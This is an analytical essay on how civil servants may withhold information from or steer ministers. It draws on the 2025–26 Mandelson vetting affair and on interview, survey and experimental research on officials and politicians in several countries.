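UK Security Vetting recommended on 28 January 2025 that Mandelson should not get clearance. Foreign Office officials granted it the next day. In September 2025, Starmer sacked Mandelson after new details emerged of his friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. According to Starmer's *2026 Statement on Security Vetting*, he first learned of the recommendation on 14 April 2026, and officials had not told any other minister. Alliance News' *UK PM says "unforgivable" not told Mandelson failed vetting* (2026) reports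 that Starmer dismissed Sir Olly Robbins, the Foreign Office's permanent secretary, two days later.

Robbins gave his defence the following week, in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He had been in the job for nine days when Ian Collard, his director of security, briefed him on the case without showing him any documents. Robbins remembered hearing that UKSV thought the case borderline and was "leaning against" clearance, but that the Foreign Office's own security team believed it could manage the risks. When an MP told him that UKSV had ticked a red box marked "Clearance Denied or Withdrawn", Robbins said that he had never seen such a form until the government published one. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Interim Permanent Under-Secretary at the FCDO* (2026) summarises a later Foreign Office letter, which confirmed that UKSV had rated the case "high concern".

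If Robbins remembered correctly, the warning had become milder before it reached him, though Collard's team may not have intended this. In the Foreign Office, unlike many departments, UKSV only makes a recommendation, and the department's own staff discuss the risks with UKSV before deciding. They might naturally have described how that discussion ended rather than which box UKSV had ticked.

Robbins argued that he had a duty not to tell ministers what UKSV recommended. Candidates for vetting disclose debts, affairs and foreign contacts because the government promises to keep them confidential. If permanent secretaries told ministers that a case had been "a tricky one", he said, candidates would stop trusting the promise. In his view, ministers were entitled to know only the outcome. He also thought that sharing his doubts would have meant passing on his own responsibility.

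Starmer accepted that the personal details had to stay secret but saw no reason to withhold the recommendation, and said that no law prevented officials from sharing it. His argument is stronger. A candidate already knows that ministers will find out if officials refuse clearance, so telling ministers that UKSV had advised against it would reveal only a little more. The guidance also allowed disclosure in exceptional cases where it would help to manage a risk. Robbins heard about the case partly because he was about to become Mandelson's line manager, and the prime minister, who was sending Mandelson to Washington, had at least as good a claim to be told.

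But Robbins didn't invent the rule to excuse himself. In September 2025 a Foreign Office minister, Stephen Doughty, told the Commons that ministers learned only the final outcome of vetting. Robbins said that Downing Street had approved this wording and wanted to make clear that ministers had played no part. When Robbins considered reading the UKSV file that month, the Cabinet Office at first told his staff that he would need a national security reason.

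His silence towards Sir Chris Wormald, Case's successor as cabinet secretary, is harder to defend. Wormald was an official, not a politician, and Starmer had asked him to review the appointment, including the vetting. UKSV's recommendation was central to that review, but Wormald didn't know about it when he advised Starmer on 16 September that officials had followed appropriate processes.

The Foreign Affairs Committee criticised both the Foreign Office and Downing Street in its report of July 2026. It found no evidence of what the Foreign Office had done to manage the risks, called the record-keeping appalling and concluded that the Civil Service Code had "been failed". It also found, in a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Mandelson appointment as US envoy ‘disastrous’ for Britain*, that Downing Street had essentially forced Mandelson on the Foreign Office. Starmer denied that his office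 had pressed for approval. Lewis (2026), in *Cabinet Office*, reports that Starmer's chief secretary told MPs in April that Robbins, Wormald and the Cabinet Office's Catherine Little all agreed that due process had been followed. The committee disagreed, saying that the usual checks had not taken place.

The Foreign Affairs Committee wanted the government to stop announcing public appointments before clearance, and to give the committee a veto over the political appointment of ambassadors. Its *Mandelson report* (2026) says the government agreed in October to discuss more scrutiny of such appointments but left the questions about vetting to a review by Sir Adrian Fulford. When the government released more papers in November, the committee's chair, Dame Emily Thornberry, said it was still unclear how the measures to manage the risks had worked in practice (Foreign Affairs Committee, *Dame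 Emily Thornberry comments on Mandelson papers*, 2026).

### Intent, self-protection, habit and rules

None of these cases contains good evidence that a civil servant hid a fact to get a policy they preferred. The Mandelson case comes closest in its effect, because Starmer said he would have withdrawn the appointment if he had known. But the Foreign Office had not chosen Mandelson, and clearing him gave Downing Street what it was asking for. Robbins acknowledged that a refusal would have left the prime minister with a very difficult problem, but insisted that this had not influenced his decision. If it did, the officials were accommodating the prime minister rather than steering him.

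Self-protection explains more of what ministers were not told than a wish to steer policy does. The Post Office had its prosecutions and reputation to defend, and the health department had decades of decisions. People who protect an institution in this way keep facts from ministers and can change what ministers decide, but they don't need a view about policy. They may just want the issue dropped.

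Habit is the most likely explanation for most of the submissions on infected blood, and probably for Rudd's briefing, where officials failed to connect what Immigration Enforcement knew with what the home secretary was about to say. A rule against disclosure best explains the silence over Mandelson. But rules and self-protection are hard to separate, because a rule that keeps a minister from hearing about a risky decision also protects the official who made it. The Foreign Office was still defending the rule in the spring of 2026, when publishing the file might already have been safer for Robbins, and this counts in his favour.

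The Infected Blood Inquiry recommended making senior civil servants legally accountable for the candour and completeness of their advice to ministers (reproduced in Haemophilia Scotland's *12 Recommendations*, 2024). This should deter an official who is tempted to leave something out, but it would do much less about one who sincerely repeats a false line, unless completeness includes a duty to check the line's source. It could also give an official in Robbins's position two conflicting duties until ministers changed the confidentiality rule.

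### Did ministers want to know?

A minister who learns an awkward fact has to act on it or be ready to explain why not. The Ministerial Code expects ministers who knowingly mislead Parliament to offer their resignation, so a minister is safer not having known the fact if it later comes out. Officials who understand this may withhold a fact to protect the minister.

Ministers had a reason not to ask questions in the infected blood case. If patients had not received the best treatment available, the government might owe compensation, for which it eventually set aside £11.8 billion. Any health secretary could have asked what evidence supported the official line on treatment. But a minister who learned that there was very little would have faced an argument with the Treasury, and might well have lost it. In the Horizon case, ministers could treat complaints as the Post Office's business because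 the company was independent. Davey at first refused to meet Alan Bates, who led the sub-postmasters' campaign, but met him later in 2010.

Downing Street seems to have been interested mostly in when Mandelson's vetting would finish. Robbins recalled frequent calls in January about whether the clearance had arrived, and none about whether it should be given. Robbins said that before he took up his post, the Cabinet Office had argued that Mandelson might not need vetting at all, because he was a member of the House of Lords and the Privy Council. By late January the King had approved the appointment and the American government had accepted it, so refusing clearance would mean a public embarrassment with a new administration in Washington. In the setter model's terms, Starmer had made his own reversion point worse by announcing Mandelson's name before he was cleared.

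This makes it harder to believe that Starmer would certainly have withdrawn Mandelson, though Robbins said he didn't doubt the prime minister's sincerity. Parallel Parliament's *Security Vetting Debate* (2026) records Dame Caroline Dinenage asking Starmer in the Commons how many times he had directly asked whether Mandelson had failed vetting. Later in the debate, Starmer said that in September he had asked about the process. The review he ordered suggests that he was not determined to stay ignorant, but asking whether officials followed the process is different from asking what they found.

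Even a sceptical prime minister would have learned little from officials' silence. In the formal models, a minister can treat an adviser's silence as a sign of bad news. But officials who follow a confidentiality rule say nothing about UKSV's recommendation whether it is good or bad, so a minister cannot infer the recommendation from their silence. Starmer could have changed the rule beforehand. He later changed the process so that ministers can no longer announce an appointment until the candidate has passed vetting.

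Downing Street also used officials to keep information from another minister. In March 2025, according to Robbins, the prime minister's private office asked him to look for an ambassador's post for Matthew Doyle, Starmer's director of communications, and told him not to mention it to the foreign secretary. Robbins was uncomfortable and advised that the appointment would be hard to defend, but he complied. The foreign secretary therefore did not know about a possible appointment in his own department.

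Ignorance did not fully protect these ministers. Rudd lost her job over a fact she said she hadn't known. The Mandelson affair contributed to Labour's heavy losses in the local elections of May 2026, and by July Starmer was standing down.

### What inquiries miss

Governments set up inquiries after disasters, so inquiries can't show how often officials keep information from ministers. Nobody investigates if a department hides a fact and nothing goes wrong, or if officials warn a minister in time. Thousands of Foreign Office staff hold the same clearance as Mandelson, but Robbins didn't know how common disagreements with UKSV were. He said they were "certainly not unheard of" and could go in either direction.

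Hindsight also makes a warning look more important than it did to an official handling many other matters at the time. UKSV's reasons for concern remain secret, and Robbins said the risks he heard about did not involve Epstein. The warning that Starmer never received may therefore have had nothing to do with the friendship with Epstein that ended Mandelson's career.

Witnesses on both sides have reputations, and sometimes other interests, to protect. Starmer was defending his position as prime minister, and Robbins declined to discuss his dismissal because he might later need to rely on what he said. Each had an interest in blaming the other, which is a good reason to prefer documents written before either knew there would be a scandal.

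Such documents do not always exist. The Cabinet Office's *Return to an Address of the Honourable the House of Commons* (2026) shows that the Commons demanded papers, minutes and electronic messages from before, during and after Mandelson's appointment. The Foreign Office recorded its decision to clear Mandelson the day after Robbins and Collard met, but Robbins said that officials could not properly have recorded that discussion on the department's ordinary computers. Only the two or three people in the room know whether Collard said "leaning against".

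## Interviews, surveys and records compared across countries

Political scientists have interviewed and surveyed large numbers of officials and the politicians they advise to learn how officials behave outside the scandals that public inquiries examine. The best-known study began at the University of Michigan in 1969 and covered the United States, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands. *Bureaucrats and Politicians in Western Democracies* (Aberbach, Rockman and Putnam, 1981) compared the results.

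### Four images of who does what

Eldersveld (1977), who was responsible for the Dutch interviews, reported that the team looked for officials two or three levels below the minister, in every field except foreign affairs and defence. It interviewed 913 of them, along with 582 members of national legislatures and, in four countries, 117 younger officials who seemed likely to reach the top. In Britain it interviewed 96 senior officials, 97 MPs and 29 younger officials, and at least nine in ten of the officials it approached there agreed to talk. The interviewers asked how policy was really made, what officials and legislators thought their jobs were, and whether the two groups trusted each other.

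The book set out four images of how politicians and officials divide the work:

- Policy and administration. Politicians decide what to do and officials carry it out.
- Facts and interests. Both help to make policy, but officials contribute facts and technical knowledge, while politicians contribute values and take sides.
- Energy and equilibrium. Politicians speak for broad groups that nobody has organised, and push for change. Officials speak for organised groups with narrower concerns, and prefer to adjust what exists.
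- Pure hybrid. The two do much the same job.

Bach (2021), in *Bureaucracies and Policy Ideas*, a review of later research, considers the extremes unrealistic for career officials in a ministry. They can't just carry out policy, because their work is to produce it, and their careers differ too much from politicians' for the two roles to merge. The middle images leave room for steering. An official who supplies the facts can leave some out, and one who speaks for organised groups may also pass on their view of the problem without noticing. A rivers team that hears from the farming lobby every week and never from river swimmers will probably tell its minister more about farmers' costs.

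But the images describe roles, and an official who contributes only facts may still determine every decision. Eldersveld acknowledged that officials' and politicians' beliefs are not enough to predict which policies they choose. The sample also had problems. Sweden supplied 317 of the 913 senior officials, many of them from independent boards that were much less involved in policy than the ministries. The Italian interviews took place during a government crisis. In the United States, 61 of the 126 senior officials were political appointees. Aberbach, Derlien and colleagues later wrote that officials and politicians differ sharply in several European countries but less so in the United States. The large share of political appointees in the American sample may partly explain that difference.

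Baekgaard, Blom‐Hansen and Serritzlew (2022), in *How politicians see their relationship with top bureaucrats*, revisited the images by surveying 3,384 local politicians in four countries. They asked about seven aspects of the relationship and used a statistical method to group politicians with similar answers, which produced six images. Five broadly matched "facts and interests" or "energy and equilibrium", but they differed in how far politicians trusted their officials, thought them loyal and relied on them for information. The sixth matched none of the original images. Politicians' answers varied with their country, the size of their municipality, and their own ideology, position and seniority.

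This evidence is a reason to avoid generalizing about what "British" or "German" officials do to their ministers. It doesn't show how often officials steer, because politicians will probably trust officials who steer them well and call them loyal.

### Officials who go looking for instructions

Most of these studies focus on the most senior officials, but people much lower down write most of the policy. Page and Jenkins (2005), in *Policy bureaucracy*, interviewed 140 British civil servants, mostly in the middle ranks. Page (2006), in *How Policy is Really Made*, drew on those interviews and his other research to describe how little guidance such officials get. One team had to redesign the system of grants to local councils. Ministers had told it little more than to make the system "fairer" and easier to understand. Those aims are nearly opposite, because a formula that allows for every council's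 circumstances is bound to be complicated. Another official had to decide for himself what a white paper on a major public service should cover.

They were not experts either. They had been in post for 17 months on average, and about half for a year or less. Fewer than a third had done similar work before. One official with no experience of policy or legislation had to write the regulations for a prominent government agency, and got help from a departmental solicitor and a colleague's uncle who was an MP.

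Such officials could have pursued their own preferences, but most seem to have spent their time trying to discover the minister's. They read speeches, white papers and the government's replies to select committees for clues. When they had done enough work to justify it, they asked for a "steer", a loose instruction from the minister that they would try to follow but could ask to change. Page and Jenkins call the habit "invited authority", because the officials sought their superiors' control rather than avoiding it.

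Officials often asked the minister for guidance by offering alternatives to choose from, and by then they had usually settled a good deal. Most of the officials Page spoke to mentioned that some of the alternatives might be straw men. Many also complained that they couldn't get the minister interested at all, particularly in complicated, uncontroversial subjects.

't Hart (2006), reviewing *Policy Bureaucracy*, accepted most of this account but thought it "too good to be true". The interviews lasted about 20 minutes, which is hardly long enough for an official to begin trusting a stranger, and the researchers didn't interview the officials' superiors or the people they dealt with outside. 't Hart wondered what the officials had chosen not to mention. They said very little, for example, about working for a weak minister or for a boss whose policy they thought wrong. An official who did steer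 ministers could easily have hidden it for 20 minutes. But the admission about straw men suggests that the officials didn't always try to look good.

### Conflict and ignorance as assumptions

If middle-ranking officials mostly want to give ministers what they want, the formal models may start from a wrong assumption. Waterman and Meier (1998) pointed out that studies of officials and their political superiors generally assume that the two have conflicting goals and that officials know more. Hardly anyone had tested these assumptions, despite the amount of research built on them. Waterman and Meier wanted to see what happens when goal conflict and officials' information advantage vary.

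Officials can steer a minister only if she knows less than they do and wants something different. Suppose the rivers team and its minister disagree about a ban on fertiliser, but she ran a farm for 20 years and knows what a ban would cost. The team can argue with her but can't easily mislead her. If she knows nothing about farming but shares the team's aims, it could steer her but has no reason to. If she knows as much as the team and shares its aims, the submission is little more than a record.

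Researchers who assume conflict between officials and ministers tend to read every approved recommendation as a victory for officials, while those who assume harmony read the same approvals as obedience. Later researchers asked officials directly. Waterman, Rouse and Wright (2004), in *Bureaucrats, Politics, and the Environment*, surveyed staff at the federal Environmental Protection Agency's Office of Water and at New Mexico's environment department. But goals and knowledge can differ from one issue to the next within the same office, so even a careful survey of an agency gives only an average.

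### Why agreement proves so little

Approval rates alone don't show whether officials steered their ministers. Suppose three ministers each approved 95 of the 100 submissions they received in a year. Transport officials worked out what their minister wanted before they wrote each paper. Health officials wrote what they themselves wanted and left out anything that might have changed their minister's mind. Education officials happened to agree with their minister.

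Political scientists use the term "anticipated reactions" for people adjusting a proposal to what they expect someone else to accept. Bach argues that this is normal in ministries, where officials have a lot of discretion but know that a minister must eventually sign. As Aghion and Tirole pointed out, counting refusals can't settle who is in control. The five refusals in each department may have come from loyal officials who misjudged what the minister would accept, or from the minister noticing that the papers were slanted.

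An official can also obey a minister and steer her in the same briefing. Page's interviews suggest that ministers set the general aim and officials work out the details, and those details can decide whether a policy has any effect. A law to confiscate drug dealers' money can have a huge loophole, depending on how it treats the family home and pensions. A law on dangerous dogs may do almost nothing if it defines them badly. A minister who asked for a tough law and signed the bill has also agreed to that definition, though she may never have thought about it.

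Officials can also guess wrongly about what a minister wants. If the rivers team believes that its minister would never accept a ban, it may leave the ban out to save her time. If she would have chosen it, the result is the same as if the team had hidden the option to protect farmers, although the team made an honest error while trying to give her what she wanted. Nobody is likely to discover the mistake, because she approves the payments and the team concludes that it guessed correctly.

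Sometimes it is doubtful whether the minister agreed at all. Before devolution, officials in the Scottish Office seem to have believed that their minister had approved the project for a Scottish Parliament building, but nobody could find a record of the approval, and the minister had since died. Page calls this the problem of presumed authority.

### Ways to tell obedience from control

A change of minister is a partial test of whether officials anticipate their ministers' wishes or control the decision. Suppose again that the minister wants fertiliser regulation at 70 on a scale from 0 to 100 and her officials want it at 50, but that her successor wants 30. Officials who anticipate their ministers' wishes will propose something near 70 to the first minister and something near 30 to the second, while officials who control the decision will propose 50 to both. Robin Butler's switch in 1974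 from Edward Heath's economic policy to Harold Wilson's opposing one fits anticipation.

In *Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements*, Wood (1988) examined how vigorously the Environmental Protection Agency enforced clean-air law between 1977 and 1985, before and after President Reagan took office. He concluded that elected politicians have limited influence over an agency with ample resources and the zeal to use them. The agency's officials evidently did not simply do what they guessed the new president wanted. But resisting a president over enforcement is foot-dragging rather than steering what he decides.

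Officials who give two successive ministers the same advice may not be steering them. The facts about rivers don't change with the government, and an honest adviser who thinks payments work better than a ban should say so to both ministers. A change of minister can show whether officials adapt their advice, but if they don't, somebody still has to find out what they left out.

Researchers can also trace where an idea began. Some of the officials behind the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, which made it easier to confiscate criminals' assets, had worked on the subject for a long time and developed ideas that the Labour Party later put in its 2001 manifesto. A historian who started with the manifesto would conclude that officials had carried out the party's promise, and would miss that the party had taken up the officials' ideas. Tracing the ideas back to officials does not show, however, that ministers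 would have rejected the ideas if they had known more about them.

Open disagreements are more informative because one side has to give way. Bach describes Mireille Paquet's study of a team of officials who developed an immigration policy. Politicians had given them a broad mandate and left the main problem undefined, so the officials defined it. Their superiors later pressed them to rewrite the proposal to fit the government's wider agenda. The officials were frustrated and made changes, but the core of the policy survived. They seem to have had real influence over the policy, though they needed the politicians' original mandate to defend it.

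Bach complains that scholars in this field often pick cases in which officials' ideas won. Such cases can show how officials prevail, but not how often, or under what conditions they fail. He wants more studies of consensus and of officials who had little influence. Drafts written before officials knew the minister's view would also help, because they show more of what officials wanted than signed submissions do. Even these drafts may reflect guesses about the minister's view, since officials start guessing on the day the prime minister appoints her.

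### What American officials tell Congress

In *Bureaucrats in Congress*, Ban, Park and You measured what officials said instead of what politicians decided, which avoids some of these difficulties. American officials regularly testify before congressional committees. When the House of Representatives changes hands in the middle of a presidency, officials who serve the same president face a committee led by the other party. Ban and colleagues expected officials to share less useful information with that committee.

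They defined useful information as "analytical", meaning factual, objective or open to checking by research. They showed online workers pairs of statements from hearings and asked which was more analytical. After 43,000 such comparisons, they trained a statistical model to score all the testimony from 0 to 100. On statements not used in training, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the human ones, where 1 is perfect.

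The main results cover House hearings between 1997 and 2012. In 2,218 appearances at hearings on legislation, officials scored about 1.1 points lower when the president's party did not control the House, a drop equal to 3.1% of the average score of 34.5. In 1,087 appearances at oversight hearings, where committees examine how agencies have behaved, the drop was about 1.8 points, or 5%, though this result was less certain when Ban and colleagues allowed for differences between agencies. Scores dropped less for witnesses from outside the federal government, and those drops could have been due to chance.

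Ban and colleagues found no significant difference in how much political appointees and career officials held back, although appointees might be expected to hold back more because they depend on the president for their jobs. An ideological gap between an agency and a committee's chair had an inconsistent effect.

A fall of 3% is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than one would expect from the number of appearances. The study compares officials who served the same president, and the House changed hands only twice under a sitting president in those years, in 2007 and 2011. The fall looked larger when Republicans ran the House, but George W. Bush was the only Republican president to serve with a Republican House in this period, so that result compares his officials with Bill Clinton's and Barack Obama's.

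The committees may have caused part of the fall. At hearings on legislation, officials spoke more often under divided government. This could mean that hostile members interrupted them more and asked more political questions, which tend to get less factual answers. If officials did hold back, they may have done so out of loyalty to the president rather than to pursue their own aims. A British official who tells an opposition-led committee as little as possible may be doing what the minister wants. The study is therefore better evidence that officials adapt what they say to their audience than that they deceive the politicians they serve.

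### Why officials have more influence in some countries

According to Bach, a later comparison by Page of five countries and the European Commission found large differences in how directly politicians control the officials who write rules. One likely reason is how long officials stay in the same job. A German official may handle one subject for much of a career, while British officials change jobs about every three years. The German official therefore knows more than the minister about the subject, and has had longer to form a view and make friends among the interest groups. British officials have less technical knowledge but are probably also less attached to any one policy. If ministers change jobs quickly too, they have less time to learn what to ask, and officials have less time to learn what their ministers want.

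Countries also differ in how they make officials responsive. Hustedt and Salomonsen, in *Ensuring political responsiveness*, compare Germany, Belgium, Britain and Denmark and distinguish three methods. Ministers can choose officials partly for their politics, bring in advisers who stand between them and the department, or rely on career officials to take political considerations into account unprompted. The third method makes anticipating ministers' reactions part of an official's job. Sweden gives each ministry a politically appointed state secretary, as senior as a British permanent secretary, who meets even quite junior officials every week. Swedish officials told Page that they always knew what their political leaders wanted. Sweden's ministries are small enough for such meetings because much of its administration is in separate agencies, but a British department might be too large.

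Officials' training may matter as much as who appoints them. Bach describes Johan Christensen's comparison of tax policy in New Zealand, which adopted radical free-market reforms, and Ireland, which kept a more conventional system. New Zealand's finance officials were mostly economists recruited in open competition. They had clear ideas about what a good tax system looked like and pressed them on ministers. Ireland's were generalists in a closed career service who waited for politicians to lead. Christensen concluded that clear ideas give officials more power to set the agenda. But Roger Douglas, New Zealand's finance minister from 1984 to 1988, was an enthusiastic reformer, so his officials may have persuaded him or given him advice he already agreed with.

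Capano, Cavalieri and Pritoni (2024) surveyed about 1,000 senior civil servants in Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain and identified three types who bring different skills and information to policy: political generalists, managers and legal advisers. A minister whose senior officials are mostly lawyers will probably hear more about what the law forbids than about what a policy would achieve, even if nobody means to steer her.

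Coalition government can both limit and increase officials' influence over ministers. The parties often write a detailed agreement before they take office, which leaves officials less to guess. But the negotiations can last for months, as they did during the Dutch interviews of 1973, and officials keep the departments running in the meantime. Once the government is in office, a minister's coalition partners can use their own departments to check her officials' proposals. Bach's account of how departments work together suggests that this check is limited. One unit usually defines the problem and drafts the proposal, and the others look mainly for harm to their own interests. The finance ministry may object that payments to farmers cost too much, but it has little reason to point out that the draft left out a ban.

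A legislature with its own expert staff can look for what officials left out. Congress has far more such staff than the British Parliament. Ban and colleagues report from their earlier work that, under divided government, congressional committees considering legislation invite fewer officials and more witnesses from universities, think tanks and Congress itself. A minister can also consult outsiders, but her own department often suggests whom to ask.

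## Experiments with politicians and officials

An approved submission can't show whether an official followed a politician's wishes or changed them. In an experiment, the researcher writes two versions of a paper and randomly assigns each politician one to read. If one group then likes the proposal much better, the difference between the papers almost certainly explains why.

Blom-Hansen, Baekgaard and Serritzlew (2021), in *How bureaucrats shape political decisions*, used experiments to test whether officials can influence policy through the information they supply. They begin with Allison's account of the air strike on Cuba, which the White House tapes have since weakened, but their argument doesn't depend on it. They reason that officials can have much influence of this kind only if they are willing to use information to influence decisions, politicians rely on that information, and the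 way officials present it affects what politicians want. They found evidence for all three conditions in data from politicians and officials in five political systems.

### Are officials willing?

Few officials would admit to a stranger that they slant their advice, so Blom-Hansen and colleagues used a list experiment, which lets people agree with an awkward statement without revealing that they did.

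Suppose a researcher divides 1,000 officials at random into two equal groups. The first group reads three harmless statements, such as "I would like a shorter journey to work", and each official reports how many they agree with but not which ones. The second group does the same with those three statements and a fourth: "I sometimes present facts so that politicians will reach the decision I prefer." An official in the second group who answers "two" doesn't reveal whether they agree with the fourth statement. But if the first group agrees with 1.7 statements on average and the second with 2.1, about 40% of the second group must have agreed with the fourth.

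The method protects everyone except officials who agree with all four statements, so researchers choose harmless statements that hardly anybody would agree with all at once. It also gives a much rougher estimate than a direct question. If officials' answers typically vary by about one statement, the true figure in this example could be 12 points above or below 40%. Asking all 1,000 officials directly would reduce the margin to about three points, but some of them would lie.

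Blom-Hansen and colleagues found that officials were generally willing to use information to influence political decisions. This is better evidence than an interview, since the officials had little reason to lie. But officials can influence a decision by honest persuasion as well as by steering. They may also rarely have a chance or a reason to do what they are willing to do.

### Which sources do politicians consult?

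Politicians may be reluctant to say how much they rely on officials, because admitting it could make them look incompetent. Researchers can instead use a decision board, a web page of closed boxes that each contain information from a different source, and record which boxes a politician opens. For example, a councillor considering a ban on fertiliser near a stream might see boxes from her officials, her party, a farmers' group and a local newspaper.

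The 2021 study found that politicians rely on information from officials. *Let's look at the facts*, Julian Christensen's 2018 dissertation, which includes earlier work with the same three researchers, calls officials a very central source compared with others in the political system. Politicians in those surveys also worried that officials had too much influence. They may depend on officials they don't fully trust because nobody else can tell them as much.

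A board is less informative when opening a box takes only a click. In a separate experiment, Christensen gave Danish councillors ten boxes of results for a public and a private school. About 72% of them opened all ten, and councillors who did not have to justify their answer spent an average of 24 seconds reading. A politician who opens every box in a survey may still read only the officials' summary when she has 50 papers to get through.

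Officials supply only some of the information that competes for a politician's attention. *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?* (Senninger and Seeberg, 2024) lists four kinds that earlier researchers thought might matter: public concern about a problem, attention from rival parties, news stories and statistics. Officials have much more control over the statistics than over the other three.

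### Does presentation change what politicians want?

Bækgaard, Blom-Hansen and colleagues argued in *Information and trust in political-administrative systems* that writers such as Niskanen had underestimated officials' power, because officials who have politicians' attention might be able to change politicians' preferences as well as the agenda. The team tested this on 1,025 city councillors in Denmark, 2,257 in Flanders, 1,756 in Italy and 884 in the United States. Christensen, a member of the team, reports the results.

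In the first experiment, councillors considered a proposal to cut libraries' staffed hours. The American version concerned walk-in hours at a police station. One group read that a neighbouring municipality had made the same change and 60% of its citizens were satisfied. Another read that 40% were dissatisfied, and a third read nothing about the neighbouring municipality. In all four countries, support was highest in the first group and lowest in the second.

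Both sentences report the same result, provided that every citizen was one or the other. A minister in the formal models would learn the same thing from either, so the models can't explain the difference. This is also a borderline case of steering, because the two groups of councillors knew the same amount about the neighbours. The official who chose the wording would know only one thing the councillors did not, that wording the same fact differently might have changed their decisions.

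In the second experiment, councillors considered a proposal to improve care for the elderly or, in the United States, parks. One group saw the proposal under an attractive title. Another read a reminder that the money would have to come from other services, whose users might protest. The cost was the same in both versions. Support differed by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to at least half the councillors moving one step, such as from neutral to agreement. The councillors already knew that budgets are limited, so the reminder probably changed what they were thinking about rather than what they knew. Officials seldom choose between a slogan and a warning of protests when they draft proposals, so ordinary differences in wording may have less effect.

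The third experiment tested whether politicians follow their allies' endorsements. Some councillors learned that a left-wing think tank supported contracting out technical services, and others that a right-wing one did. The results were inconsistent. In Italy, either endorsement raised support, whatever the councillors' own politics. Right-leaning American councillors became more favourable even when the think tank was left-wing. An official therefore can't count on persuading a minister by telling her that her allies like a proposal.

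Christensen and Oliver James also tested whether the order of facts matters, using 1,304 British citizens. Each read six facts about a school, one good, one bad and four neutral. People who read the good fact near the end were slightly more willing to send a child there, but their opinion of the school was not clearly higher. Everyone had to page through all six facts, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a minister stops reading partway through.

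### Facts that politicians resist

Danish political parties disagree about using private firms to run public services. Christensen showed Danish councillors a table about two providers of care for the elderly. The first had 83 satisfied users and 17 dissatisfied ones, and the second had 127 satisfied and 43 dissatisfied. The second had more satisfied users, but the first had a higher satisfaction rate, at 83% against about 75%.

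Councillors' political views affected whether they picked the right provider when the table labelled the providers municipal and private, but not when it labelled them A and B. With the municipal and private labels, a councillor whose views fitted the correct answer perfectly had an estimated 92% chance of finding it, compared with 57% for one whose views contradicted it most. Ordinary citizens were biased too, and the difference in bias between them and the councillors was not statistically significant.

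Politicians who read the evidence correctly can still avoid an unwelcome conclusion by changing their priorities. In another experiment, one school had better test scores and the other had happier pupils, so councillors had to decide which mattered more. Those who favoured the public sector tended to put pupils' wellbeing first. But when they learned that the school with the better scores was public and the other was private, most of them put scores first. It is harder for an official to object to a change in priorities than to correct a mistake in arithmetic.

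Martin Baekgaard and colleagues tested 954 Danish politicians, expecting more evidence to reduce this bias. According to Christensen, who worked on the study, the politicians compared a public and a private rehabilitation centre on one, three or five kinds of treatment, and one centre did better on all of them. Politicians' existing views affected their answers more when they had five sets of figures than when they had one. Christensen suggests that they were overloaded, since each extra set required another calculation. If so, longer annexes won't make a busy minister rely less on her existing views.

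Asking councillors to justify their answers to someone who disagreed also made them more biased. Their estimated chance of being right rose to 98% when the answer suited them best and fell to 44% when it suited them least. Among citizens, the same request seemed to reduce the bias. Only councillors with several years in office became more biased, not the newly elected. Christensen thinks politicians learn on the job to defend a position when challenged, and ministers have to do this all the time in Parliament.

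Officials therefore find it difficult to steer a politician away from firm views, even when they have a genuine warning to give. They probably have the most influence over technical questions that the minister has never had to take a position on.

### Politicians who change their minds

Politicians don't always resist evidence. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* reported in 2025 on an experiment with 232 elected local policymakers in the United States, including mayors, councillors and school board members. Each read either strong or weak evidence on two of four policies. Conservatives tend to favour two of the four (stand-your-ground self-defence laws and focused deterrence, a crime-reduction strategy), and liberals the other two (rent control and cash assistance for people on low incomes).

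The strong evidence came from several studies with large samples, and the weak evidence from a single small study or an anecdote, such as a local news story about one cash programme in Birmingham, Alabama. Strong evidence raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence hardly changed it. Ideology somewhat affected how people judged the evidence. Conservatives, for instance, found the case for cash assistance less convincing even when it was strong.

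The American and Danish results are compatible because the participants had different tasks. The Americans read what researchers had found and said whether they supported the policy, whereas the Danes had to work out the answer from raw numbers. The American sample was also small, drawn from a database of more than 15,000 local officials, and people who agree to take part in such a survey may be more open to evidence than their colleagues.

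If politicians do respond to strong evidence, whoever selects that evidence has more power over them. Suppose the rivers team wants payments to farmers. If it has only a story about one village where payments worked, sending that story to the minister would probably achieve little. But if it has several large studies in favour of payments and several against, and sends her only the favourable ones, she might become noticeably keener on payments.

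### Advice games in the laboratory

Economists have tested the theory of cheap talk in games where volunteers, often students, earn money depending on the outcome. In *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2006), Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-yi Wang had one player, the adviser, learn a secret number and send a message about it to another, the decider, who then chose a number. The decider earned most by matching the secret number, but the adviser earned most if the decider chose a higher one.

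Cai and Wang found that advisers passed on less information as the two players' interests moved apart, as Crawford and Sobel had predicted. But their messages still revealed more of the truth than the theory predicts, and deciders relied on them more than they should have. One explanation is that players think only a step or two ahead. An adviser adds a little to the true number and the decider subtracts a little, but neither continues the reasoning to the point where the message means nothing. If officials behave the same way, a minister who discounts their warnings as heavily as the theory implies will often discount them too much.

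In *The Lure of Authority* (2013), Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening ran a laboratory game based on Aghion and Tirole's model. Players in charge tended to keep decisions even when they would have earned more by delegating them. They also put in more effort than was profitable, while many subordinates put in too little. The players in charge seem to value authority for its own sake. A minister who feels the same will keep decisions she has no time to study, and then approve her officials' recommendations largely unread.

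Elected politicians also have a reason to delegate that laboratory players lack, because delegation can hide their part in an unpopular result. Dynes and Fox (2020) described decisions to elected municipal officials in the United States and found that these politicians were more likely to delegate or postpone a decision that divided two groups of voters they needed. Politicians may therefore keep technical decisions that officials would handle better and delegate contentious ones that voters expect politicians to make.

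### From a survey to a minister's office

The framing experiments measured councillors' opinions straight after they had read a few sentences about an imaginary proposal. A careless answer had no consequences for them, whereas a minister could ask questions, take time to decide or send the paper back. More care might weaken the effect of wording, but a minister with a full red box may read a paper no more carefully than a councillor reads a survey. The experiments also did not test the effect of reading the same slant in paper after paper for a year, as a minister might if her department has a settled view.

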